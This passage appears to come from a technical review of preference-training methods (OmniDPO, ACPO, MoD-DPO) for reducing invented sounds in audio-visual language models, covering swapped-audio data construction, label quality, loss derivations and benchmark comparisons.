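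It is less clear why zeros did worse than noise. One possible reason is that many of the original answers are still correct when the track is silent. "No, the police car is not making sound" is as true of a silent track as of the garden sound, so the answer does not need to change. It would also be true of most random tracks.

A more detailed answer reduces this problem. The answer "No, a dog barks and a woman laughs" becomes false when the barking and laughter are removed from the track. An input pair should therefore use an answer that names something present in the original stream and missing from the corrupted one.

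### ACPO: splitting captions and swapping sound

Baid and colleagues designed ACPO to reduce invented sounds. They had found that giving VideoLLaMA2 more video frames lowered its accuracy on AVHBench questions about sound from 76.8 to 74.0 percent, but adding sound raised its accuracy on questions about the picture from 61.5 to 77.2 percent.

ACPO starts with 5,000 VALOR clips whose captions describe sound and picture together. GPT-5 splits each caption into a visual part and an audio part. For example, it would split "A police car drives past a row of shops with its siren wailing" into "A police car drives past a row of shops" and "A siren wails."

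The researchers then replace the sound with a track from another clip. They use ImageBind, a model that converts pictures and sounds into comparable vectors, to score how closely each candidate track fits the picture, and divide the swaps into high- and low-similarity groups based on these scores.

Suppose ACPO puts the garden sound under the picture of the police car. It can then make two pairs:

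- **Answer pair:** For the prompt "Describe what you hear", the better answer is "A dog barks while a woman laughs" and the worse one is "A police car drives past a row of shops."
- **Input pair:** The answer is the full original caption, including the siren. The better version of the clip has its own sound, and the worse version has the garden sound.

Both versions in the input pair have the same picture and answer, so the model can tell which is better only from the sound. In the answer pair, the worse answer describes the picture correctly, whereas MoD-DPO's worse answer describes the sound incorrectly.

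ACPO's choice corrects models that describe the picture when asked about the sound. In one of the paper's examples, the track contains a man speaking and birdsong, but the untrained model answers that a man is leading cows up a hill. However, a model could avoid that mistake by describing sounds it has guessed from the picture. MoD-DPO makes this harder by prompting GPT-4o to write both descriptions in the same tone and style, so they differ mainly in which sounds they mention.

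ACPO's input pairs partly fill this gap by lowering the probability of a caption that mentions a siren when the audio has none. In another example, a picture of frogs is paired with audio of a woman speaking and a cat meowing. The model trained with ACPO identified both sounds correctly, while the untrained model and three versions trained in other ways reported a croaking frog.

Baid and colleagues measured what each kind of pair adds by leaving out one kind at a time and testing the model on AVHBench questions about sound.

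| Training pairs | Accuracy (%) | Precision (%) | Recall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both kinds | 79.9 | 78.2 | 82.8 |
| No answer pairs | 79.1 | 76.2 | 84.6 |
| No input pairs | 79.3 | 78.3 | 81.0 |

Without the answer pairs, more of the model's "yes" answers were wrong. Without the input pairs, it missed more real sounds. These differences make sense, but the changes in accuracy are smaller than the test's margin of error of about 1.6 points. OmniDPO's kinds of pair also made up 40 percent of the training data and may have partly compensated for the missing pairs.

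### Adding noise or swapping the sound

Baid and colleagues argue that adding noise does not directly address invented sounds, because a noisy track still broadly agrees with the picture. With a light hiss added to the siren, the sound and the picture both still support "a siren", but the input pair trains the model to be less sure of that correct answer.

Heavy noise can hide the siren completely, but then the model can solve the pair by detecting the noise, without recognising a siren or telling it apart from other sounds. With the garden sound, both versions of the clip are clean, so the model has to use the content of the audio. A swap also provides a new right answer, "a dog barks", which the picture does not suggest, while noise can only make the old answer less certain.

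The experiments support this argument only in part. Baid and colleagues trained the same base model with ACPO and with their own version of OmniDPO. On AVHBench questions about sound, ACPO scored 79.9 percent and OmniDPO 78.4 percent. The gap was wider when the models had to describe the sound of swapped clips, where ACPO scored 30.6 and OmniDPO 18.9 on CIDEr, a measure of how closely the wording matches a reference description. But ACPO also splits its captions and includes noisy pairs, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of swapping.

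MoD-DPO tested this more directly by comparing types of corrupted copies, and random noise did slightly better than a random clip (79.93 versus 79.03 percent). Swaps may still have an advantage, because MoD-DPO's training set already contained many swapped clips, so the model saw real conflicts however the copies were corrupted. The two studies are consistent if swaps matter most in the clips the model is asked about. For the corrupted copy, removing the original content may be enough.

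### How different the new sound should be

Pairing a picture of a police car with the sound of a dog barking creates an obvious conflict. A soundtrack closer to what the picture suggests, such as traffic without a siren, creates a conflict that is harder to detect because only the siren is missing. It may therefore teach the model to attend to the audio more closely. But the closer the soundtrack is to what the picture suggests, the more likely it is to contain a siren too, which would remove the conflict.

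Baid and colleagues compared different levels of similarity and found that some made the model overcorrect towards sound, meaning that it stopped inventing sounds from the picture but started relying on the sound to answer questions about the picture. The level that reduces invented sounds the most is therefore not necessarily the best.

In another experiment, Baid and colleagues used ordinary supervised fine-tuning on captions for swapped clips, without pairing the captions with worse answers. Accuracy on questions about sound stayed at 74.0 percent, but accuracy on questions about the picture fell from 77.2 to 64.3 percent. They conclude that ACPO's gains come from its preference pairs and not just from the swapped clips.

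That conclusion may not hold for other ways of training on swaps. Ma and Lin got most of their improvement with ordinary cross-entropy, but they balanced the answers and included questions about both sound and picture. They also trained the language model, whereas ACPO trains only the audio projection layer. A set with swapped clips should probably include questions about the picture, as MoD-DPO's does.

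### When the labels are wrong

Each pipeline depends on models that can hallucinate. In OmniDPO, Qwen2-Audio might describe only traffic, and Qwen2.5-VL might add a siren because it sees the police car. The better answer would then contain the kind of error that training should remove. Qwen2.5-VL can also guess the siren without any summary, which would leave little difference between the two answers.

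MoD-DPO's audio model never receives the picture, so the picture cannot mislead it, but it can still miss a faint siren. GPT-4o would then list the police car as silent, label "No" as the better answer, and write a true answer as the worse one. The later check would not catch this error, because GPT-4o compares the answer with the same faulty description, not with the audio track.

GPT-5 has a similar limitation in ACPO because it splits the captions without access to the clips. If the person or model that wrote a caption inferred a sound from the picture, GPT-5 cannot detect this. It also cannot restore a sound that the caption left out.

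Sorting objects by name can also produce wrong labels. MoD-DPO instructs GPT-4o to treat a sound source as visible if a similar object is in the picture. If a silent dog is on screen while a different dog barks behind the camera, the silent dog gets the label "making sound".

### Swaps that agree by chance

Two recordings often share a sound such as speech. If half of the clips in a collection contain someone talking, a quarter of random swaps will pair two clips that both contain speech. This matters more for some pairs than for others.

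In MoD-DPO, the labels usually remain correct because they come from descriptions of the actual picture and the actual track. If both recordings contain a police siren, "yes" is still the right answer to a question about the siren, but the pair contains no conflict.

The same coincidence makes the label wrong in an ACPO input pair. Suppose the caption is "A man talks while he chops onions" and the new track also has a man talking. The caption fits both versions of the clip, but the model is trained to treat it as a worse fit for the swapped version. Similarity scores for a whole clip may miss this, since two very different scenes can share a sound.

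A simple safeguard is to compare the sounds named in the two clips' captions and reject a swap if the new track still fits the old description. Selvakumar and colleagues did something similar for their test clips, using captions to pair each video with an unlikely soundtrack. A strict filter would remove some of the hardest useful swaps, so borderline cases are worth checking by hand.

### Edits that give the swap away

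A swapped audio track may start abruptly, differ in volume from the original tracks, or stop before the picture does. If only swapped clips have these faults, a model can learn to detect the edit. If the correct answer for most swapped clips is "no", the model could answer "no" without comparing picture and sound. This shortcut would raise scores on test clips made in the same way but fail on unedited recordings.

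The original clips should therefore go through the same processing as the swapped ones, with both cut to the same length, matched in volume, and saved in the same format. It also helps to use each track once with its own picture and once with another, as in Ma and Lin's sets of four, so that the track's contents alone can't be used to identify a swap.

Developers can test for leftover clues by training a small classifier to identify swapped clips from the sound alone. If the set has equal numbers of original and swapped clips, the classifier should be right about half the time on new recordings. A clearly higher score means the tracks still contain a clue.

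### Spot-checking the pairs

Chen and colleagues had two people review every OmniDPO sample and removed any that either reviewer flagged as wrong or poor. The reviewers' agreement was high, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.82 (0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is complete agreement). Some of the remaining labels could still be wrong, because two people can make the same mistake, especially if both watch the picture while judging the sound.

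Baid and colleagues checked a random tenth of the captions in their evaluation set and found that 95 percent had the right facts and assigned them to the right stream. If the set had two captions for each of its 400 original clips, the check covered 80 captions, and the true share could plausibly be between 88 and 98 percent. The check also does not measure the accuracy of ACPO's training captions, which GPT-5 made from text alone, whereas Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the evaluation captions with access to the sound or the picture.

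Small error rates add up when a pair depends on more than one caption. If each caption is right 95 percent of the time and the errors are independent, both captions are right in only about 90 percent of pairs.

Reviewers should therefore check finished pairs as well as captions. They should first listen to the track without the picture and write down what they hear, then watch the picture without the sound, and only then read the two answers and decide whether the better one is true and the worse one false. For an input pair, they should decide whether the answer fits one version of the clip better than the other.

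It makes sense to sample original clips, high-similarity swaps and low-similarity swaps separately, and to do the same for each type of question, because a good overall average can hide a group with many bad labels. With 100 pairs per group, a measured label accuracy near 95 percent has a margin of error of about 4 points, which is precise enough to find a group that needs relabelling.

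## Choosing a preference loss that makes the model use both streams

A model can often lower the DPO loss on a correct preference pair by using the picture alone, so it may not learn to use the sound. OmniDPO and ACPO address this by comparing the probability of one answer given two versions of a clip. MoD-DPO keeps DPO's comparison of two answers and adds terms for invariance and sensitivity. When Chaubey and colleagues trained models with plain DPO, OmniDPO and MoD-DPO on the same pairs, the MoD-DPO model was the most accurate on questions about sound. It learned to say when a sound was absent without becoming much worse at recognising real ones.

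### How a model can satisfy plain DPO by looking alone

Take the recording of a police car with its siren wailing. The better answer mentions the siren and the worse one leaves it out. Write ρ for the log-ratio in the DPO loss, with *v* for the picture, *a* for the sound and *q* for the question:

$$\rho(y \mid v, a) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid v, a, q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid v, a, q)}$$

The loss for one pair is then

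$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta[\rho(y_w \mid v, a) - \rho(y_l \mid v, a)]\big).$$

Suppose the model learns to mention a siren whenever it sees a police car, and the log-ratios reach +2 for the better answer and −3 for the worse one. With β = 0.1, the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.474, the same as if the model had reached those log-ratios by recognising the siren. The model can bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero by moving the two log-ratios further apart, without ever using the sound.

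This stops working if the same picture also appears with a different sound and the opposite preference. The habit then lowers the loss on one pair to 0.474 but raises it on the other to 0.974. The average is 0.724, which is higher than the loss with no training. Plain DPO can therefore reward listening, but only if the data balance the two cases. The newer losses are meant to achieve the same effect with less carefully balanced pairs.

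### Comparing one answer across two versions of a clip

Chen and colleagues, who built OmniDPO, add a loss that keeps the answer fixed and changes the sound:

$$L_{\mathrm{aud}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta[\rho(y_w \mid v, a) - \rho(y_w \mid v, a')]\big)$$

Here *a*′ is a noisy copy of the sound. The corresponding loss *L*<sub>vis</sub> uses a noisy copy of the picture. The full loss is *L*<sub>DPO</sub> + *L*<sub>vis</sub> + *L*<sub>aud</sub>, with equal weights.

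If training moves the answer's log-ratio to +2 with the true sound and −3 with the altered one, the loss is again −log σ(0.1 × 5) = 0.474. This time, a model that uses only the picture cannot reach that loss, because it gives the answer the same probability with either sound. If the reference model also ignores the sound, the two log-ratios are equal and the loss stays at 0.693. If the reference model makes some correct use of the sound, a model that stops using it gets a loss above 0.693.

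ACPO's input pairs, which Baid and colleagues call audio-sensitivity pairs, use the same formula but replace the noisy copy with a track from another recording.

The formula looks like DPO, but DPO's derivation does not cover it. The normalising term in DPO's reward, β log *Z*, cancels only when both answers belong to the same clip. With two different clips, the difference in reward is

$$r(v,a,y) - r(v,a',y) = \beta[\rho(y \mid v,a) - \rho(y \mid v,a')] + \beta \log \frac{Z(v,a)}{Z(v,a')},$$

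and the loss leaves out the last term.

This term can be large. For example, suppose β is 1 and the reference model answers "Yes" to "Do you hear a siren?" with probability 0.8, whether or not the track has one. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the best policy under DPO's original objective has a log-ratio for "Yes" of 0.135 with the siren and −0.295 without it. These differ by only 0.43, while the rewards differ by 1. The loss therefore underestimates how well the ideal model already tells the two clips apart. It pushes the model in a sensible direction, but it is a heuristic, and its theory does not determine how far to push.

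The contrast also doesn't provide a correct answer for the changed sound. Training can make "a siren wails" less probable over a garden soundtrack without making "a dog barks" more probable. Another problem is that the contrast applies to the whole caption. Over the garden sound, "A police car drives past a row of shops with its siren wailing" is still right about the picture, but the model can lower the loss by making the words "police car" less probable too. The sound would then start to influence descriptions of the picture. Baid and colleagues found that sensitivity pairs used alone can make a model rely too much on the sound, while their full mixture of pairs avoided this.

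OmniDPO has a further problem with questions about one stream, because its formula applies both contrasts to every answer. For "Do you hear a siren?", the visual contrast trains the model to be less sure of a correct "Yes" when the picture is noisy, even though the picture should not affect the answer. When Chen and colleagues used only the visual contrast, Qwen2.5-Omni's rate of correct denials fell from 90.5 to 66.0 percent on CMM questions about false associations among picture, sound and language. A safer version would alter only the stream the question asks about.

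### Comparing a description of the sound with one of the picture

ACPO applies the plain DPO loss to answer pairs, also called audio-attribution pairs. For a clip whose audio has been swapped, the loss favours a description of the new sound over a description of the picture. Both answers are conditioned on the same clip, so the normalising term cancels and the DPO derivation holds.

The picture does not suggest the better answer here, but a model can still lower the loss without listening, just by learning that "Describe what you hear" never calls for a description of the picture. If the log-ratio of the worse answer drops to −10 and that of the better answer stays at 0, the loss falls to 0.313. The sensitivity pairs therefore have to teach the model which sounds are present.

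For ACPO, Baid and colleagues put its two kinds of pair into one training set with OmniDPO's kinds of pair and minimise the same loss over everything. ACPO's two kinds have no separate weights, so their proportions in the training set determine how much each contributes to the loss.

### Deriving MoD-DPO

MoD-DPO starts a step earlier, with the reinforcement learning objective behind DPO. That objective rewards good answers and penalises distance from the reference model, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they separate. Chaubey and colleagues add two more distances. For a question about sound, the objective is

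$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - \beta_{\mathrm{inv}}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, p_{\mathrm{inv}}) + \beta_{\mathrm{sens}}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, p_{\mathrm{sens}}).$$

For a question about sound, *p*<sub>inv</sub> is the model's answer distribution when the picture is corrupted, and *p*<sub>sens</sub> is its answer distribution when the sound is corrupted. The third term penalises the model if corrupting the picture changes its answers, and the fourth rewards it if corrupting the sound changes them. For a question about the picture, the two corrupted copies are swapped. Training alternates between batches of questions about sound and batches about the picture.

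The derivation treats *p*<sub>inv</sub> and *p*<sub>sens</sub> as fixed during each training step. Each KL term then splits into a part with log π and a part with the log of the other distribution. Collecting the log π parts gives a total weight of

$$\tau = \beta + \beta_{\mathrm{inv}} - \beta_{\mathrm{sens}}.$$

The sensitivity weight has a minus sign because its KL term is a bonus. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each π(*y*) equals the same constant, which keeps the probabilities adding up to 1:

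$$r(y) - \tau \log \pi(y) + \beta \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y) + \beta_{\mathrm{inv}} \log p_{\mathrm{inv}}(y) - \beta_{\mathrm{sens}} \log p_{\mathrm{sens}}(y) = \text{constant}$$

Solving for π gives the optimal policy:

$$\pi^*(y) \propto e^{r(y)/\tau}\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\beta/\tau}\; p_{\mathrm{inv}}(y)^{\beta_{\mathrm{inv}}/\tau}\; p_{\mathrm{sens}}(y)^{-\beta_{\mathrm{sens}}/\tau}$$

The loss rewards an answer that stays probable when the picture is corrupted and penalizes one that stays probable when the sound is corrupted. For example, it penalizes "A siren is wailing" if the model would still report the siren when the audio is replaced with pure noise.

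To get a loss, one solves the same equation for the reward and subtracts the worse answer's reward from the better one's. The constant cancels because both answers share the clip. Write *D* for the log-odds of the better answer over the worse one, log *p*(*y<sub>w</sub>*)/*p*(*y<sub>l</sub>*), with a subscript for the distribution:

$$L_{\mathrm{MoD}} = -\log \sigma(z), \qquad z = \tau D_\theta - \beta D_{\mathrm{ref}} - \beta_{\mathrm{inv}} D_{\mathrm{inv}} + \beta_{\mathrm{sens}} D_{\mathrm{sens}}$$

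With both new weights at zero, this is plain DPO.

Chaubey and colleagues compute no gradients for the corrupted clips, which has a consequence that is easy to miss. The gradient of the loss is

$$\nabla L_{\mathrm{MoD}} = -\tau\, \sigma(-z)\, \nabla D_\theta,$$

so each pair pushes the model in the same direction as plain DPO does, towards the better answer on the uncorrupted clip. The invariance and sensitivity terms only change how hard it pushes. OmniDPO's contrasts, on the other hand, directly lower the probability of the answer on the altered clip.

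Suppose the model sees the police car, hears the garden, and prefers the siren answer, with *D* = −2. Corrupting the picture raises the log-odds to +3, and corrupting the sound lowers them to −6. At the start of training, with the paper's settings (β = 0.1, β<sub>inv</sub> = 0.02, β<sub>sens</sub> = 0.05), *z* is −0.3 and σ(−*z*) is 0.57, compared with 0.50 under plain DPO. MoD-DPO thus puts more weight on pairs where the picture misleads the model and the sound contains the right answer. The effect is modest here but can be much larger for long answers, because their log-odds add up over many tokens.

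The invariance weight is the smaller of the two because the other stream sometimes helps, as when a bark confirms that a blurry animal is a dog. The same objection applies to strict invariance for muffled speech. In tuning, results became clearly worse when β<sub>inv</sub> rose above 0.02. Chaubey and colleagues report this tuning on AVHBench and CMM, the benchmarks they also use for the main results, so their final scores are probably a little too high.

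### A plus sign that should be a minus

The first version of the MoD-DPO paper gives τ as β + β<sub>inv</sub> + β<sub>sens</sub>, but the sign before β<sub>sens</sub> should be a minus. The second version, from March 2026, corrects the sign below the loss and in the appendix, but not below the optimal policy. With the paper's settings, the minus sign gives a τ of 0.07 and the plus sign gives 0.17.

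A simple case shows which sign is right. Suppose every answer earns the same reward and corrupting the clip changes nothing, so the reference model and both corrupted predictions share one distribution. The optimal policy should then be that distribution, which requires the exponents in the formula to add up to 1. With the minus sign they do (1.43 + 0.29 − 0.71 = 1 after rounding). With the plus sign they add up to 0.41, so the formula flattens the probabilities for no reason.

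The difference matters from the first step. Before training, the model and the reference model are the same, so *D*<sub>θ</sub> and *D*<sub>ref</sub> have the same value *D*. With the minus sign,

$$z = \beta_{\mathrm{inv}}(D - D_{\mathrm{inv}}) - \beta_{\mathrm{sens}}(D - D_{\mathrm{sens}}).$$

If corruption changes nothing, *z* is 0 and every pair starts with a loss of 0.693, as in DPO. The plus sign adds 2β<sub>sens</sub>*D*, or 0.1*D*, to *z*. A pair the model gets wrong, with *D* = −4, starts at 0.913, and one it gets right, with *D* = +4, starts at 0.513. The first pair gets about 50 percent more weight than the second. This weighting might help in practice, but it does not follow from the objective.

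The plus sign also makes τ, which multiplies the gradient, 2.4 times as large. Many optimisers rescale gradients and would largely cancel this effect. But with a larger τ, the log-odds also have to move less to reach a given loss, so training can settle closer to the reference model.

Anyone who implements the loss with the minus sign has to keep τ positive, which means keeping β<sub>sens</sub> below β + β<sub>inv</sub> (0.12 at the paper's other settings). Above that, the formula no longer describes a maximum, and the loss trains the model away from the better answer. Chaubey and colleagues found that their model correctly denied absent things far less often once β<sub>sens</sub> passed 0.1. This is consistent with the minus sign but does not prove which sign their training code used.

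### The text-only penalty

A question can suggest an answer without any clip, since a model may tend to answer "Yes" to "Do you hear a siren?" from habit. MoD-DPO++, the extended version of the method, adds a penalty to the reward for answers that the question alone makes probable. The paper's final loss is

$$L_{\mathrm{MoD++}} = L_{\mathrm{MoD}} - \gamma \log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid q)},$$

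with γ = 0.05.

As printed, the new term cannot affect training. It uses only the frozen reference model, so it adds a fixed number to each pair's loss and leaves the gradient unchanged. The text describes the penalty as part of the reward, which would put it inside the logistic function. There it would change the pairs' weights, but in an unhelpful direction. For a silent police car, the reference model favours the worse answer, "Yes", when given only the question. The term would raise *z* and reduce the weight of the kind of pair that corrects this habit.

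To work as the paper describes, the term would have to be inside the logistic function and use the text-only probabilities of the model being trained, with gradients flowing through them. The code may well differ from the printed formula, since Chaubey and colleagues report that accuracy on "yes" questions falls sharply when γ is large, and the term as printed is a fixed number, which could not cause that drop.

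The penalty's measured benefit is small. It raised the AVHBench average from 79.74 to 80.42 percent, a difference within the margin of error. In the CMM group that tests over-reliance on language, where the penalty should help most, Qwen2.5-Omni improved by 1.0 point on questions about things that were present and 0.7 on questions about things that were absent.

### OmniDPO in three studies

Chen and colleagues trained all the parameters of Qwen2.5-Omni and MiniCPM-o 2.6. Both rival papers later retrained OmniDPO as a baseline on their own data. The table gives accuracy on AVHBench questions about sound.

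| Study | Model | Before (%) | After OmniDPO (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniDPO | Qwen2.5-Omni | 67.6 | 77.5 | 9.9 |
| OmniDPO | MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 72.8 | 76.7 | 3.9 |
| ACPO | VideoLLaMA2 | 74.0 | 78.4 | 4.4 |
| MoD-DPO | Qwen2.5-Omni | 77.4 | 80.8 | 3.4 |
| MoD-DPO | MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 74.5 | 75.4 | 0.9 |

OmniDPO helped in every case, but its largest gain came from an unusually low starting point. In Chen and colleagues' test, before this training, Qwen2.5-Omni answered "yes" 81 percent of the time and claimed to hear 64 percent of the sounds that were absent. After OmniDPO, it claimed to hear 40 percent, the same as its rate before training in Chaubey and colleagues' test. The two groups probably used different prompts or read the answers differently. It is more reasonable to expect a gain of 3 to 4 points than 10, though rivals measured the smaller gains and had less reason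 to tune OmniDPO carefully.

In Chen and colleagues' study, plain DPO barely helped Qwen2.5-Omni with AVHBench questions about sound and lowered its accuracy on questions about the picture from 74.1 to 71.7 percent, while OmniDPO raised it to 84.4 percent. On the CMM questions that test over-reliance on the picture, the model correctly denied 56.5 percent of absent sounds before training, 66.0 percent after plain DPO and 63.5 percent after OmniDPO. With 200 questions, the difference between the last two figures is too small to rank the methods.

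### ACPO on VideoLLaMA2 and two other models

Baid and colleagues trained the audio projection layer of VideoLLaMA2 on 5,000 pairs, which took about three hours on one GPU. They trained three baselines in the same way: supervised fine-tuning on ordinary captions, plain DPO on ordinary clips, and OmniDPO.

The correct answer to half of the AVHBench questions is "yes", so the reported precision and recall are enough to calculate how often each model invented a sound and how often it missed a real one. The CMM column gives the share of absent sounds that the model correctly denied in the group that tests over-reliance on the picture. The last column gives the scores for the models' descriptions of the sound.

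| Training | Absent sounds reported, AVHBench (%) | Real sounds missed, AVHBench (%) | Absent sounds denied, CMM (%) | CIDEr on swapped clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.5 | 11.5 | 64.5 | 13.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 31.2 | 16.5 | 71.5 | 16.9 |
| Plain DPO | 37.0 | 11.1 | 72.0 | 16.5 |
| OmniDPO | 24.9 | 18.4 | 77.5 | 18.9 |
| ACPO | 23.1 | 17.2 | 82.0 | 30.6 |

ACPO cut the share of invented sounds by over 40 percent, but the model also missed more real ones, with recall falling from 88.5 to 82.8 percent. Part of the improvement therefore comes from a stronger bias toward answering "no". That bias can't explain all of it, because the model gained more than three times as many points on absent sounds as it lost on real ones.

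The captions are better evidence that the model used the sound, because a habit of denial does not help it describe a woman's voice and a cat. ACPO more than doubled the CIDEr score on swapped clips, while OmniDPO raised it by less than half. ACPO also raised the score on original clips from 27.9 to 43.6. Part of both gains must come from wording, because ACPO trains on short captions that describe only sounds, the references have the same form, and CIDEr rewards similar phrasing.

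The gain seems to come more from how the model handles conflict than from better hearing. Accuracy on the sound-only group in CMM stayed at 85.5 percent, and every method in the study missed the brief clink of a coin under speech.

Some results suggest overcorrection. In one example, a model asked to describe both streams correctly reported speech and a crinkling sound, but described a package with a sandwich in it only as "crumpling plastic". In the CMM group on over-reliance on sound, correct denials fell from 84.5 to 82.0 percent. Baid and colleagues point out that a model can score high in this group just by ignoring the sound, so a small drop is expected when a model starts using the sound.

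Training adapters and the projection layer with ACPO also improved video-SALMONN 2 and Qwen2.5-Omni, so the method's gains are not limited to VideoLLaMA2.

### MoD-DPO and its rivals on the same pairs

Chaubey and colleagues used their own preference pairs, including the swapped clips, to train every method, so their comparison comes closest to isolating the effect of the loss. However, they trained MoD-DPO for one epoch (one pass through the data) and the baselines for four. The table shows Qwen2.5-Omni's results on AVHBench questions about sound. They label the first two columns "precision" and "recall", but define them as accuracy on questions whose correct answers are "yes" and "no", respectively.

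| Training | Real sounds recognised (%) | Absent sounds denied (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.9 | 59.8 | 77.4 |
| Plain DPO | 93.5 | 65.9 | 79.7 |
| OmniDPO | 86.4 | 75.2 | 80.8 |
| MoD-DPO | 93.6 | 71.4 | 82.5 |
| MoD-DPO++ | 93.8 | 73.0 | 83.4 |

OmniDPO produced at least as many correct denials of absent sounds as MoD-DPO++, but also many more false denials of real ones. The losses may explain this difference. OmniDPO trains the model to be less confident when a stream is noisy, and this lower confidence may carry over to clean clips with faint sounds. MoD-DPO trains only on choices between two answers to an uncorrupted clip.

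On MiniCPM-o 2.6, MoD-DPO++ raised correct denials from 66.8 to 76.6 percent and left the recognition of real sounds unchanged. Its accuracy was 79.49 percent, apparently about 3.6 points higher than plain DPO's. The paper lists plain DPO at 78.86 percent, but plain DPO's scores on "yes" and "no" questions average 75.86, so the published figure appears to contain a wrong digit.

In the CMM group that tests over-reliance on the picture, Qwen2.5-Omni denied 67.7 percent of absent sounds before training, 63.5 percent after plain DPO, 69.9 percent after OmniDPO and 75.1 percent after MoD-DPO++.

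This table shows how each part of the loss contributed to the AVHBench average, which includes the questions about whether sound and picture match:

| Training | AVHBench average (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 72.07 |
| Text-only penalty | 73.88 |
| Plain DPO | 74.46 |
| Invariance | 76.04 |
| Sensitivity | 77.02 |
| Invariance and sensitivity | 79.74 |
| All three | 80.42 |

The figure for plain DPO comes from the paper's main comparison. The first row of the paper's breakdown is labeled as the method with all three weights set to zero, which should be plain DPO, but its scores match the untrained model's. The new terms add about 6 points over plain DPO, rather than the 8 measured from that row. Sensitivity and invariance each help, and their combined gain is slightly more than the sum of their separate gains. The text-only penalty alone did no better than plain DPO.

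About 60 percent of the rise in average accuracy from 72.07 to 80.42 percent comes from the questions about matching, where accuracy went from 54.7 to 69.7 percent. Accuracy rose 6.0 points on questions about sound and 4.0 on questions about the picture. Matching improved even though no training question asked about it, but the gain on sound questions is more relevant to someone who wants fewer invented sounds. Chaubey and colleagues also tried adding matching questions and joint captions, using a version of the loss that drops invariance because both streams are relevant. The average stayed about the same, at 80.33 percent.

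They also used questions about the picture to measure whether the model had become more sensitive to the picture and less sensitive to the irrelevant sound. Before training, corrupting the picture lowered the average log-likelihood of the correct answer by 1.50, and corrupting the sound lowered it by 1.09. After training with MoD-DPO++, the drops were 2.48 and 0.25. Corrupting the sound therefore reduced the probability of the correct answer to about a third of its original value before training, and to just under four-fifths afterward.

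This is good evidence that the loss changed which stream the answers depend on, even though no gradient flowed through the corrupted clips. But the measurement covers only questions about the picture, so it does not show that the picture lost influence over questions about the sound. It also uses corrupted streams, which are easier to recognise as abnormal than a clean soundtrack from another recording.

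### Which loss to use

Neither the ACPO paper nor the MoD-DPO paper compares its method with the other's, so the evidence does not show which works better. The choice depends mostly on the kind of answer and the labels available.

For yes-or-no questions and other short answers, it makes sense to start without a preference loss. If the training set contains all four pairings of picture and sound from two recordings, the hinge loss that Ma and Lin use needs no reference model or written worse answers, and the balanced data keeps the model from succeeding by using only the picture.

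For descriptions, a reasonable base is plain DPO on swapped clips, with rejected answers that name the sounds the picture suggests. If the available captions mix sound and picture, an audio contrast like ACPO's is worth adding because it needs only the original caption and another soundtrack. It should not be the only loss, because it never gives the model a correct description of the new sound.

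MoD-DPO suits a dataset that includes both questions about sound and questions about picture, each clearly specifying its stream. It should use the minus sign in τ, and the text-only penalty can wait until the rest works. MoD-DPO also takes little compute to train. The additional passes for corrupted clips need no gradients, and Chaubey and colleagues report that MoD-DPO++ converged after 1,500 steps, compared with 3,000 for OmniDPO and 5,000 for plain DPO, and used less than half of OmniDPO's total compute.

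The choice of preference loss also depends on how much harm each kind of error does. OmniDPO makes a model miss some real sounds. That could be acceptable in a tool that checks footage for a gunshot, where avoiding invented sounds may matter most, but not in one that alerts deaf users to alarms.

If training is impossible, contrastive decoding is an alternative. It runs the model on the real clip and a distorted one, then favours words whose probability depends on the real clip. In Chaubey and colleagues' comparison, an audio-visual version called AVCD raised the AVHBench average from 72.07 to 75.57 percent, less than half the gain from MoD-DPO++. AVCD also makes every answer slower.

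### Which weights to train

Training only the audio projection layer is the most cautious option because it can't change how the model handles inputs without sound, such as pictures with text. ACPO's results show that this can be enough to considerably reduce how often the model reports sounds that aren't there.

But the projection layer has no access to the question, so any change to it that helps with "What do you hear?" also affects "What do you see?" This may be why supervised fine-tuning on swapped clips damaged VideoLLaMA2's answers about the picture so badly. A projection layer is therefore a good place to start when invented sounds are the main problem and the model rarely invents sights.

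Adapters in the language model are the better default when a model has to follow the sound for one question and the picture for the next. They can change how the later layers use each stream, and Ma and Lin found them as effective as full retraining at reducing the picture's influence. Adapters also simplify DPO, because switching them off restores the original weights, which can serve as the reference model without a second copy in memory.

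Full training, which Chen and colleagues used for OmniDPO, is harder to justify on this evidence. No study compared it with adapters under the same preference loss, and OmniDPO's large gain on Qwen2.5-Omni has other explanations. Full training may still be worth trying if adapters stop improving while the loss on new conflict pairs remains high.

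## Building a judge that checks both sound and picture

Preference training and reinforcement learning both need a judge to decide which response is better. People can't listen to every clip, so developers usually use a model as the judge. Three kinds are in use, and they differ mainly in the input they receive and how they were trained.

| Kind of judge | What it receives | Why it might accept an invented siren |
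|---|---|---|
| Text-only | The response and written references for the clip | The reference wrongly mentions a siren |
| Omni-modal | The response and the clip's picture, sound or both | The police car on screen suggests a siren |
| Trained reward model | The response and the clip | Its training pairs never required it to use the sound |

### Judges that compare text with text

A police car on screen can't directly mislead a judge that doesn't receive the picture. The caption-based judge that Selvakumar and colleagues used had rank correlations with human ratings of 0.816 for sound and 0.732 for picture. Judges that receive the clip itself have much lower correlations in the studies below, but the tasks differ, and comparing two texts is probably easier than judging a clip.

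A single score does not show which part of a caption is wrong. To locate errors, Tang and colleagues, who developed the model video-SALMONN 2, split a clip's contents into atomic events, each a short statement of one thing that someone can see or hear. A text model counts the events that a caption omits or makes up, and the caption with fewer errors becomes the better answer in a preference pair.

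Suppose the list of events for a clip of a police car with its siren off is "a police car passes", "traffic hums" and "people talk". The caption "A police car passes with its siren on" leaves out two of these events and adds one that didn't happen. "A police car passes while people talk" leaves out only one and adds none, so it ranks higher.

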